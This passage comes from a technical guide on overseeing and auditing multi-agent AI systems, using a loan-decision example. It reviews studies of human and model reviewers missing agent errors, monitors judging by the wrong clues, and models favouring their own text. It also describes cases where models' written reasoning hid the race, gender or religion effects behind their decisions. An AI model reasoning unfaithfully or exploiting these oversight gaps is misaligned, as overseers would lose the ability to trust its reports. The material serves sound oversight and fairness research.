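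Most of the detector's errors came from counting any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. It also missed agents that noticed a wrong result without repeating the call. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without comment. Checking depended on the task. Three models repeated between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations in arithmetic problems, but none did so in chemistry problems, where the numbers were harder to work out without the tool.

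The same weakness could affect the loan trace. If agent A reads the statements twice and overlooks the payment of 900 both times, this kind of detector would mark the income as verified. A reviewer has to open the record that the label refers to, as with LEDGER's *checked_by* edges.

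## Having the reasoning checked by an independent reviewer

The loan officer who signs agent C's memo is supposed to be a check on the agents. Whether she could have caught the misread income depends on what she could see and what would have happened if she had objected.

### What independence requires

An independent review is a check by someone who did not produce the decision and who can reach a judgement without relying on the system's own account. Putting a person into the process doesn't guarantee that. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns of workflows in which the person sees too little, arrives too late, has no affordable way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it. For the loan, the requirements are:

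- The reviewer did not build or run the agents, and nobody judges her by how many files she closes.
- She can open the bank statements, the policy and the outside records, as well as the memo.
- She has time to read them.
- She knows enough about lending to notice income that agent A left out.
- She can overturn the recommendation, and the refusal letter doesn't go out until she has decided.

A lender can calculate whether a reviewer has enough time. If reading the statements properly takes 15 minutes per file, a reviewer can finish 32 files in an eight-hour day. If the lender assigns her 80, she has six minutes for each and will have to skip most of the statements.

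Reviewers' competence can also decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems wears down the skills needed for oversight, and that constant requests for approval lead people to stop reading what they approve. It adds that rules on human oversight, such as those in the AI Act, list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation. Its proposed remedies include rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and preserving their expertise. To preserve expertise, a lender could have each reviewer process a few applications a week without the agents.

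### Why reviewing only the memo fails

Suppose two applicants each pay 1,100 a month on debts. One earns 2,300 a month. The other earns 3,200, but agent A has misread her income as 2,300. Agent C could write the same memo for both. Even a careful officer couldn't tell from the memos which one is wrong, because only the bank statements differ.

*The Observability Gap* (2026) describes a related problem with an agent that wrote code to build 3D scenes. A person who saw only the finished scene could report that objects were missing, but not that an earlier step had caused a timeout. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), the agent never fully completed a task with this kind of feedback, but it made progress again once the feedback drew on the code. The experiment had one evaluator and one type of task. The loan officer is in a worse position than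 that evaluator because her memo doesn't look wrong.

People are much better at finding errors when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes an obvious failure and sometimes a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the obvious failures. They often missed the hidden defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misinterpreted the evidence. In the loan case, repeating the division of 1,100 by 2,300 would be a generic check, while adding up the incoming payments of 1,500, 800 and 900 could reveal the defect.

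### How much people catch by reading a trace

A reviewer given the full trace can see the evidence but has a great deal to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people find errors this way. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps with screenshots.

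In the first study, participants worked with the normal display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

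The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants had to judge whether finished answers were correct, and could still open the full trace.

| Display | What it emphasized | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps in order | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | A written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

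Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An officer could also find the process in the loan run reasonable, since one agent read the statements, another found the policy and a third compared the figures.

The final study combined requirements, assumptions and links to the evidence in one interface, and compared it with the normal display. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface (37 of 48 judgements) and 72.9% with the normal display (35 of 48). The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

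Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 without it. Those who missed an error were more confident with the interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it. With so few cases, the time saving could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is only just statistically significant. Confidence may have been higher because the interface relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

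A similar screen for the loan might show a tick next to "Income taken from bank statements". Showing an assumption such as "Counted two of three monthly payments" would be far more useful, because it would direct the officer to the missing 900. But agent A can state that assumption only if it left the payment out deliberately.

### Passages, full documents and model-written explanations

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material. They asked 162 members of the US public to each judge 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about conservation. The researchers had arranged for about 30% of the answers to be wrong. One group of 54 had the full article, another had three passages selected by keyword search, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

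| Supporting material | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| Model-written explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but they conceal a large difference in how many errors people caught. The last column follows from the two before it. If a is the share of correct answers that a group accepts and m is the share of wrong ones, then:

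acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3m

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting accuracy from acceptance and solving for m gives m = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the group with model-written explanations, m is about 60%, so these participants caught only about 40% of the errors. Their overall accuracy stayed high because they accepted about 98% of the correct answers. A lender that measures only how often its reviewers are right could miss how few errors they catch.

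The experiment tested explanations under difficult conditions, since the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and participants in this group couldn't open the article. Professional reviewers might also be more careful. Irons and colleagues suggest that explanations presenting the case for and against an answer may do less harm. But agent C's memo is also a justification written by a model, so an officer who sees only the memo is in much the same position as this group.

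The passages worked well for simple facts, such as where a study took place. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with explanations, and there were signs that they also did better than those with passages. A monthly income is this kind of answer, since a search for passages matching agent A's calculation could miss the payment of 900.

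### When an explanation makes checking easier

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's wrong output when the person could have caught the error. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that it is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting, and an explanation helps only if it changes that comparison.

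"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which a total of 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones they reduced it, because checking the AI's route with an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand also reduced overreliance, as did higher pay for correct answers.

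Research reviews from 2026 largely agree. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that people relied less on wrong answers when they had sources or could see an inconsistency. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Blanchard and colleagues also note that most studies measure only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

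These findings may not fully apply to agents. Jarmak points out that nearly all the evidence on oversight in that review predates agents that work through long tasks, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial verification tasks. The percentages from any one study therefore don't reliably predict how a lender's own staff will perform.

Even so, the principle is easy to apply. The lender could show agent A's total next to a list of all incoming payments, with the counted ones marked. The officer would spot the uncounted 900 within seconds.

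The officer might still skip the check, particularly after a hundred correct files. Designers can use a cognitive forcing function, which makes a person think before accepting an answer. For example, the software could require the officer to enter the applicant's income from the statements before it shows agent A's figure. This also counters anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer already seen. If she enters 3,200 and then sees 2,300, she can tell that one of the figures is wrong.

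Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment with 199 participants in which forcing functions reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the most effective versions the worst ratings, so a lender that judges its software by staff satisfaction might remove them. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that forcing functions also made people reject more correct answers.

### Review by another model

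A second language model could read every file, which people often can't do. It might catch the missing payment if it had the bank statements, but with only the memo it would be no better placed than the officer. Even with the statements, its agreement with agent A would be weaker evidence than it seems.

Ding and colleagues explain that models tend to give higher scores to text they recognize as their own, an effect associated with how predictable the text is to them. A reviewer that uses the same model as agent C may therefore judge the memo too favorably. A panel of different models reduces the problem only to the extent that the models really differ. Debate between copies of one model can also end in confident agreement on a mistake that seems plausible to all of them. Ding and colleagues think real independence comes from a check that the model can't write for itself, such as an executable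 test or an outside measurement.

A second reviewer can be much less useful if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two models each miss 40% of wrong incomes. If their misses are independent, 16% of the errors, or 8 out of 50, will get past both models. If both fail on the same badly scanned pages, 40%, or 20 out of 50, will get past both. A human reviewer can also miss the same errors as a model. An officer who reads agent A's extracted text instead of the scanned statement can't see a line that the extraction dropped.

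Models can also judge by the wrong clues. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which models monitoring simulated traders relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role. Removing the names lowered the models' detection scores by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained classifier outperformed the models.

A better use of a model may be to choose which files people read. Jarmak describes an experiment on hidden misbehavior by agents in which sending selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything. The false alarm rate was 1% of harmless cases. At that rate, 950 correct loan recommendations would lead to about 10 unnecessary reviews, which is manageable, but a million harmless actions would lead to 10,000. The lender would also need to check some files that the model did not select, to find out what the model misses.

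### A design proposed for trading agents

Ren and colleagues propose a way to use a model in reviews without relying on its word. It divides the work into three parts:

1. Ordinary software keeps the records, reruns decisions on the same inputs and compares the agent's books with those of its brokers.
2. A language model reconstructs what happened and drafts findings. Each finding must cite the records behind it and the strength of that evidence. The model can read the records but not change them, and it belongs to a different model family from the agent under review.
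3. A person in internal audit, or a supervisor, signs off on the findings.

The strength of evidence depends mainly on who controls it. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence rank lowest, followed by internal logs, then reruns and tests of the model's internals. Confirmation from an outside source, such as a broker's statement, ranks highest. The required citations serve a similar purpose to LEDGER's claim-to-evidence graphs, but they appear in a separate reviewer's findings.

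For the loan, the software could get the applicant's payments directly from her bank with her permission, add them up and flag the difference between 3,200 and 2,300. The model might then write, "Agent A's income figure (record 14) omits a monthly payment of 900 (record 9, line 3)." The reviewer would open line 3 and correct the file. In this example the software finds the error by simple addition, and the model only saves the reviewer some searching.

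The design is weaker if the lender has only scanned statements. Another model would have to read them before the software could add anything up, and it might drop the same line as agent A. Getting the figures from the bank avoids that problem.

People may also defer to a well-written draft, so Ren and colleagues want the reviewer to read the cited records rather than the model's summary. This helps the reviewer check the findings in the draft, but the reviewer still won't see a problem that the model left out. The design is still only a proposal. They suggest testing it by planting known faults and measuring how many of the affected decisions the model recovers. They would also compare the model's findings with those of the ordinary software alone, to see whether the model adds anything.

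### Measuring what reviewers catch

A list of approvals doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Ding and colleagues point out that if the record contains only "accept" or "reject", a careful approval looks the same as one given without checking. A low rejection rate may mean that the agents are accurate or that the reviewers aren't checking their work.

Suppose the agents make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 40% of them. The reviewers correct 20 and leave 30, so the error rate falls only from 5% to 3%. In practice, the lender sees the 20 corrections but doesn't know how many errors remain. It can estimate that number in three ways.

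The lender can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some of its own. It would take files with known correct answers, remove a payment from the income total, have agent C write a memo consistent with the altered total, and mix the files into the normal workload. Reviewers should know that the lender does this, but not which files it has altered, and no altered file should lead to a real letter. If reviewers catch 16 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. Since they also caught 20 real errors, this suggests there were 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50 real errors in total, of which they missed 30. Given the interval for the catch rate, the number missed could be from about 16 to 56. These estimates will be too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

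A second reviewer can decide the same applications from the source documents, without seeing the memo or the earlier decision. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and 10 of these are the same. The estimated total number of errors is then (20 × 25) ÷ 10 = 50. This assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If they tended to find the same easy errors and had 15 in common, the estimate would fall to about 33 even if there were really 50, and the review would look better than it was.

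The lender can also take a random sample of the files that reviewers passed and have someone check them against the sources. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 60 files is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so finding no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%. In the example above, where 30 errors remain among 980 passed files, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 15% of the time. To lower the limit to 1%, the lender would need about 300 files with no errors, which would take 75 hours to check at 15 minutes each.

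The lender should also use these measurements when buying agents, comparing systems by the amount of review they need as well as by their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 loan applications, that difference would mean 96 more reviews, or 24 hours of work.

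A random sample may contain few applicants with several sources of income, although agent A is most likely to leave out a payment in those files. Jarmak recommends deliberately including cases where the automated checks are likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the actual mix of cases. If such applicants make up 10% of all files but half of the sample, their error rate should have a weight of 10% in the overall estimate.

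## Detecting bias across a chain of decisions

Agent A's misreading could be an isolated error or a kind of error that affects some groups more than others. The lender can't tell which from the applicant's file alone. It has to compare her with an otherwise identical applicant from another group, or compare the groups as a whole.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

These comparisons test for different problems. Unequal treatment means the system decides similar cases differently because of a sign of group membership, such as a name. Unequal outcomes mean one group receives fewer favorable decisions than another, whatever the reason. US lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. A system can have either without the other.

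Suppose agent A ignores names but leaves out a payment in a quarter of files with three or more sources of income. Such files make up 10% of applications from group 1 and 40% of those from group 2. Agent A will get the income wrong for 2.5% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. Swapping names won't reveal this, because agent A misreads the same statements just as often under any name. Comparing outcomes between the groups can reveal it, but the lender has to choose its measure carefully.

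The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favorable outcomes by that of the most favored group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests a problem. If every applicant in the example qualifies and every misreading leads to a refusal, the approval rates are 97.5% for group 1 and 90% for group 2, and the ratio is 0.92. The lender would pass while wrongly refusing people in group 2 four times as often. It should also compare how often it refuses qualified applicants in each group, which means rechecking files against the bank statements.

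Now suppose agent C refuses a few borderline applicants because of their names. Swapping names can reveal this, but comparing outcomes between groups may not, because real differences in income and debt can hide a small effect. Those differences can also produce a gap in outcomes when there is no unequal treatment.

### Running paired files through the whole chain

Researchers tested employers with paired applications long before language models existed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

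The lender can run the same kind of test on its agents:

1. Take a set of loan files and make two copies of each, with names that signal different groups.
2. Change the name everywhere it appears, including the bank statements and the outside records.
3. Run each copy through all three agents as a separate case, and clear the agents' memory in between.
4. Count the pairs in which the two copies get different decisions.

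Suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Group 2 copy approved | Group 2 copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 copy approved | 700 | 40 |
| Group 1 copy refused | 20 | 240 |

The 940 pairs with matching decisions carry no information about a difference between the groups. If names had no effect, chance would split the other 60 roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that, where b and c are the two counts of mismatched pairs:

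χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (40 − 20)² ÷ 60 ≈ 6.67

The p-value is about 0.01, so a split this uneven would occur by chance in about one test in 100. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives a statistic of 6.02 and a p-value of about 0.014.

The approval rates are 74% and 72%, a gap of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 3.5). The adverse impact ratio is 0.97, so the system would pass the four-fifths rule even though it probably reacts to names. Pairing makes such a small gap detectable. If the lender treated the 740 and 720 approvals as coming from unrelated applicants, the p-value would be about 0.31.

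McNemar's test can't detect an effect of names when swapping them changes equal numbers of decisions in each direction. To check for such an effect, the lender can run each file twice under the same name. If swapping names changes 60 decisions in 1,000 but rerunning with the same name changes only 15, names are affecting individual applicants even if the groups have equal approval rates.

When a test covers six groups, the fair comparison for the gap between the highest and lowest scores is the same gap across six runs of the same file. Comparing it with the gap between only two runs can suggest bias where there is none, because six random scores spread further than two. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for normally distributed scores, the six-group gap is on average about 2.25 times the two-run gap even without any bias. An earlier draft of the paper had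 treated a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

### Unrealistic pairs and proxies

The files in a pair must be plausible and differ only in the group they signal, which is hard to achieve. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had one language model write altered files and another check them. The check removed 42% of the factors they had planned to test, because the alterations risked changing something else too. Some odd combinations still got through, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. A model may react to the oddness of such a file rather than to the group it signals.

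Names also suggest social class. When Morla and colleagues checked how people perceived the names they used, impressions of social class varied with impressions of race. A difference between paired files therefore reflects everything the name suggests, so the lender shouldn't attribute it to race alone.

Other details in a résumé can act as proxies for group membership, so deleting names isn't enough to prevent bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college alumni network to anonymized résumés. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown and Emory). The models favored applicants from the historically Black colleges. This preference could also reflect the colleges' prestige or region, but it shrank when the researchers neutralized race inside the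 models, which suggests that race was part of the reason.

Postcodes are harder to test. If the lender changes only the postcode, the rent and local bank branch in the file may no longer match it. If the lender changes those too, the test measures the effect of more than the neighborhood's demographic makeup. The lender can instead compare postcodes that have similar rents and house prices but different demographics. A difference in results shows only that the postcode affects the model's output, so the lender still has to decide whether its policy gives any reason for that effect.

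### Three steps that pass and a chain that fails

Suppose an applicant must pass each of the lender's three agents in turn. The table gives the pass rates at each step among the applicants who reach it.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Step 2 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Step 3 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Whole chain | 0.612 | 0.473 | 0.77 |

Each step passes the four-fifths rule, but the chain fails it because the ratios multiply. Of 1,000 applicants from each group, 612 get through from group 1 and 473 from group 2. Three vendors could each publish a satisfactory audit of their own product while the lender's combined system failed the rule.

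A chain of decisions can be unfair even when groups have identical pass rates at every step. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines combinations of parts that are fair on their own. In one example, everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of passing a step. Half of group A has weak qualifications and a 50% chance, while the other half has strong qualifications and always passes. Both groups therefore pass a single step 75% of the time.

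Dwork and Ilvento consider applicants who need to succeed at only one of two attempts, such as students applying to two colleges. If everyone in group B has a 75% chance at each attempt, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half always succeeds, then 93.75% of group B and 87.5% of group A succeed at least once. Group A has the advantage when applicants must pass every step in a chain. After three independent steps, 0.75³ = 42.2% of group B remains, compared with (0.5³ + 1³) ÷ 2 = 56.3% of group A. The ratio of B to A is 0.75, although each step would have a ratio of exactly 1 if the lender tested it separately on all applicants.

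The same thing happens with individuals. Dwork and Ilvento mainly use a definition under which a system is fair if similar people have similar chances:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are the chances of approval for applicants u and v, and D(u, v) is how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision. Suppose D is 0.1. A step that approves the two with chances of 0.9 and 0.8 is fair because the difference does not exceed D. If applicants must pass two such steps, their chances become 0.81 and 0.64, and the difference of 0.17 is unfair. The definition doesn't specify who decides how different two applicants are, which could be the most disputed part for a loan.

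Dwork and Ilvento also prove that designers can build fair systems from parts that look unfair. Testing one component therefore can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

A chain of decisions can also pass a fairness test for large groups while treating a smaller group within them unfairly. In another of their examples, an employer's job advertisement competes for space with advertisements for household goods. The household advertisers outbid the employer for new mothers, so the employer bids more for women in general. The overall numbers for men and women then match, but new mothers still don't see the job. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a similar result in a real audit of public employment services, where overall parity between men and women hid differences by age, salary level and combinations of characteristics.

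### Finding the step where the difference enters

If the whole-chain test finds a difference, the lender can look for its source by swapping the signal at one step and holding everything else fixed. Morla and colleagues define the disparity at a component c as:

Δ(c) = E[δ(a(g), a(g₀))]

where a(g) is the action when the component receives the signal for group g, a(g₀) is the action for the reference group, and δ measures the difference between them. E means the average over many files. The idea is the same as replacing one step in a replay, except that the replacement changes only the group signal.

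| Where the signal changes | What the lender does | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved data | Agent B searches outside records under the other name | The search returns different records, such as a stranger's default under a common surname |
| A model's judgement | Agent C gets the same figures with the other name | Agent C reacts to the name |
| Handoff summary | Agent C gets the notes agent B wrote about the other copy, with the name removed | The name affected agent B's wording |
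| Human reviewer | Different officers get the same memo with different names | The officers react to the name |

The effects of the individual steps may not add up to the difference for the whole chain, because two steps may each be enough to cause a refusal, as the applicant's debts and default were in the earlier example. The lender should also run the test in reverse, starting with the signal changed at every step and restoring it one step at a time.

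Handoff summaries deserve attention because they can look anonymous and still be influenced by the candidate's name. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four older models write nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés with names signaling eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the candidate's fit, and almost none of the summaries included the name. The factual sentences changed little with the name, but the assessment sometimes changed noticeably, especially in the open models.

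The researchers then asked two models to score candidates on a scale of 1 to 10, using the résumé, the whole summary or only the assessment sentence.

| Share of candidates whose scores varied by 2 points or more across names | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |

When the judges read résumés, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. This pattern disappeared or became negligible when the judges read only the assessment sentence, but individual scores became less stable. An audit that compared group averages would have missed that instability.

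Some of this instability is unrelated to names, because the model writes a new sentence each time. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the wording most, rerunning the model with the same name changed it too. The lender could therefore find most of the fragile cases by running each file twice under the same name, without knowing anyone's group, and send them to a person for review.

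That person may not correct the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice that favored certain races. They followed the advice up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters searching by hand on a real recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than automatic matching did, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer. Unlike the people in the experiment, these recruiters did their own search instead of reacting to a recommendation. Both results fit the earlier evidence for having an officer work out the income before seeing agent A's figure.

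### What hiring and lending tests have found

The direction of bias in hiring tests has changed over time. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, based on about 6,000 real job postings, and asked whether to call each candidate. A positive gap in the table means the model favored White or male candidates.

| Model | Race gap, percentage points | Gender gap, percentage points |
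|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14, not significant | +0.11, not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap was a little larger than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White candidates. Nine favored Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear difference.

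Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. They also required one-word answers and turned off reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to an agent that reads a long file and writes a memo.

In a smaller test, Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, loans and medical triage from four models, including one called Fable, using names that signaled six combinations of race and gender. Out of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, four showed consistent differences between groups after correction. All four were in hiring, and candidates with White male names scored lowest in each, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. In one, the model advanced 50.0% of candidates with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, an adverse impact ratio of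 0.774.

The lending tests showed no consistent difference, but each used only 12 profiles, too few to rule out a modest effect. A lender shouldn't treat this result as evidence that its own system is fair.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used real mortgage applications and changed the neighborhood instead of the name. Four small open models made 267,936 evaluations, with and without instructions to avoid bias. The instructions did not consistently reduce racial disparities and sometimes increased them. Across the models, they also widened the disparity in how often "Other" was the stated reason for refusal.

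An applicant can hardly contest a refusal when the stated reason is "Other", and a creditor that gave that reason to a US applicant would not be providing the specific reasons that Regulation B requires. The lender should compare the stated reasons in its paired files as well as the approvals. McNemar's test counts two refused copies as a match even if one letter cites a debt ratio the applicant can check and the other gives no useful reason.

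### Bias that appears once the context is realistic

A simple test can miss bias that appears under more realistic conditions. Karvonen and Marks started with hiring tests in which instructions to avoid bias worked well, leaving gaps of less than 2 points between groups in four open models. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions against bias, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Across all their tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

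The effect was hard to predict. With Meta's culture description, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases don't explain the direction of the bias.

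In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 10 to 11 points, and its decisions on 63 résumés changed when the signaled race or gender changed. None of the written reasoning for those decisions acknowledged race or gender as a factor.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models' activations. They averaged the activations for inputs that signaled each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction for race and another for gender. As the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint along each direction:

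v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction as a unit vector, v·u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 4 along u and the other averages 2, every activation moves to 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the researchers had found the directions using other data. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

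Lenders using a hosted model usually can't use this method or other internal methods. It also wouldn't help when agent A overlooks an applicant's third payment, because that error doesn't depend on the model recognizing the applicant's group. The experiments covered only Black and White candidates, and only men and women. Most lenders will benefit more from the finding that the test should use the live system's exact instructions, policy documents and approval targets.

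### Factors that nobody thought to test

Name swaps test only the factors that someone has chosen. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of factors. A language model reads about 30 sample files and proposes factors that might matter. A second model writes versions of each file with the factor strengthened and weakened, and the model under test decides on both. The software compares the decisions using McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of factors. It reports a factor as unmentioned if the model's written reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

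They tested this on seven models and three tasks, one of which used 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their files signaled a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of files with identical finances, it reasoned that the debt ratio was a decisive obstacle in one but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

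Every unmentioned effect of gender or race that was counted favored women or minorities. But three models also favored loan applicants with fluent English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favored applications written in a formal tone. A lender that tested its model by swapping only applicants' names could conclude that the model slightly favors minorities and overlook a disadvantage for people writing in their second language.

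The researchers tested the method by secretly instructing a model to apply 40 biases, and the software detected 34 of them. It can only find factors that a model proposes. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic effect, including ones that a lender could justify. For example, the lender would have to decide, probably with its lawyers, whether fluent English is relevant to repaying a loan.

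### Whether bias grows between agents

Some studies report that bias grows as agents pass work to one another. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) found that communication between agents could more than triple the strength of stereotypes. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), Li, Gao and Wang had agents choose among three people of different ages, genders and races, and each agent read the earlier agents' reasoning. Across eight older models, the choices became more lopsided along a chain of four agents.

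Li and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. If the first agent gives the three people chances of 60%, 20% and 20%, and a later one gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the coefficient rises from 0.27 to 0.40. But it would also rise if the agents became more confident for a good reason, so a rise doesn't by itself show harm to a group.

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 systems, each with three different models that debated until they agreed, and had them predict credit risk or income. Compared with the individual models, the systems had a slightly smaller median gap in accuracy between men and women, with a change of −3% for income and −8% for credit. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit.

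In one system, the three models had accuracy gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 separately, but gaps of 0.133 and 0.136 when they debated, depending on the debate format. The income test covered only 488 people, so a few changed predictions could account for the increase. Large percentage increases can also come from a gap that was initially close to zero. The results still support testing the combined system, because the separate models' gaps predicted its gap poorly.

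In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Jiang and colleagues planted bias by secretly telling agents to favor one gender in borderline cases when predicting whether students would pass a course. They measured bias by adding the fall in the favored group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. One system had a conventional statistical model, an agent that explained the data, one that made a prediction and one that acted as judge. The judge decided only when the statistical model and the predicting agent disagreed.

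Wu and colleagues conclude that biases in several agents can add up to more than their sum. Their results for mathematics students, with instructions to favor women, are more mixed:

| Model | Sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone | Effect of biasing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
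| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

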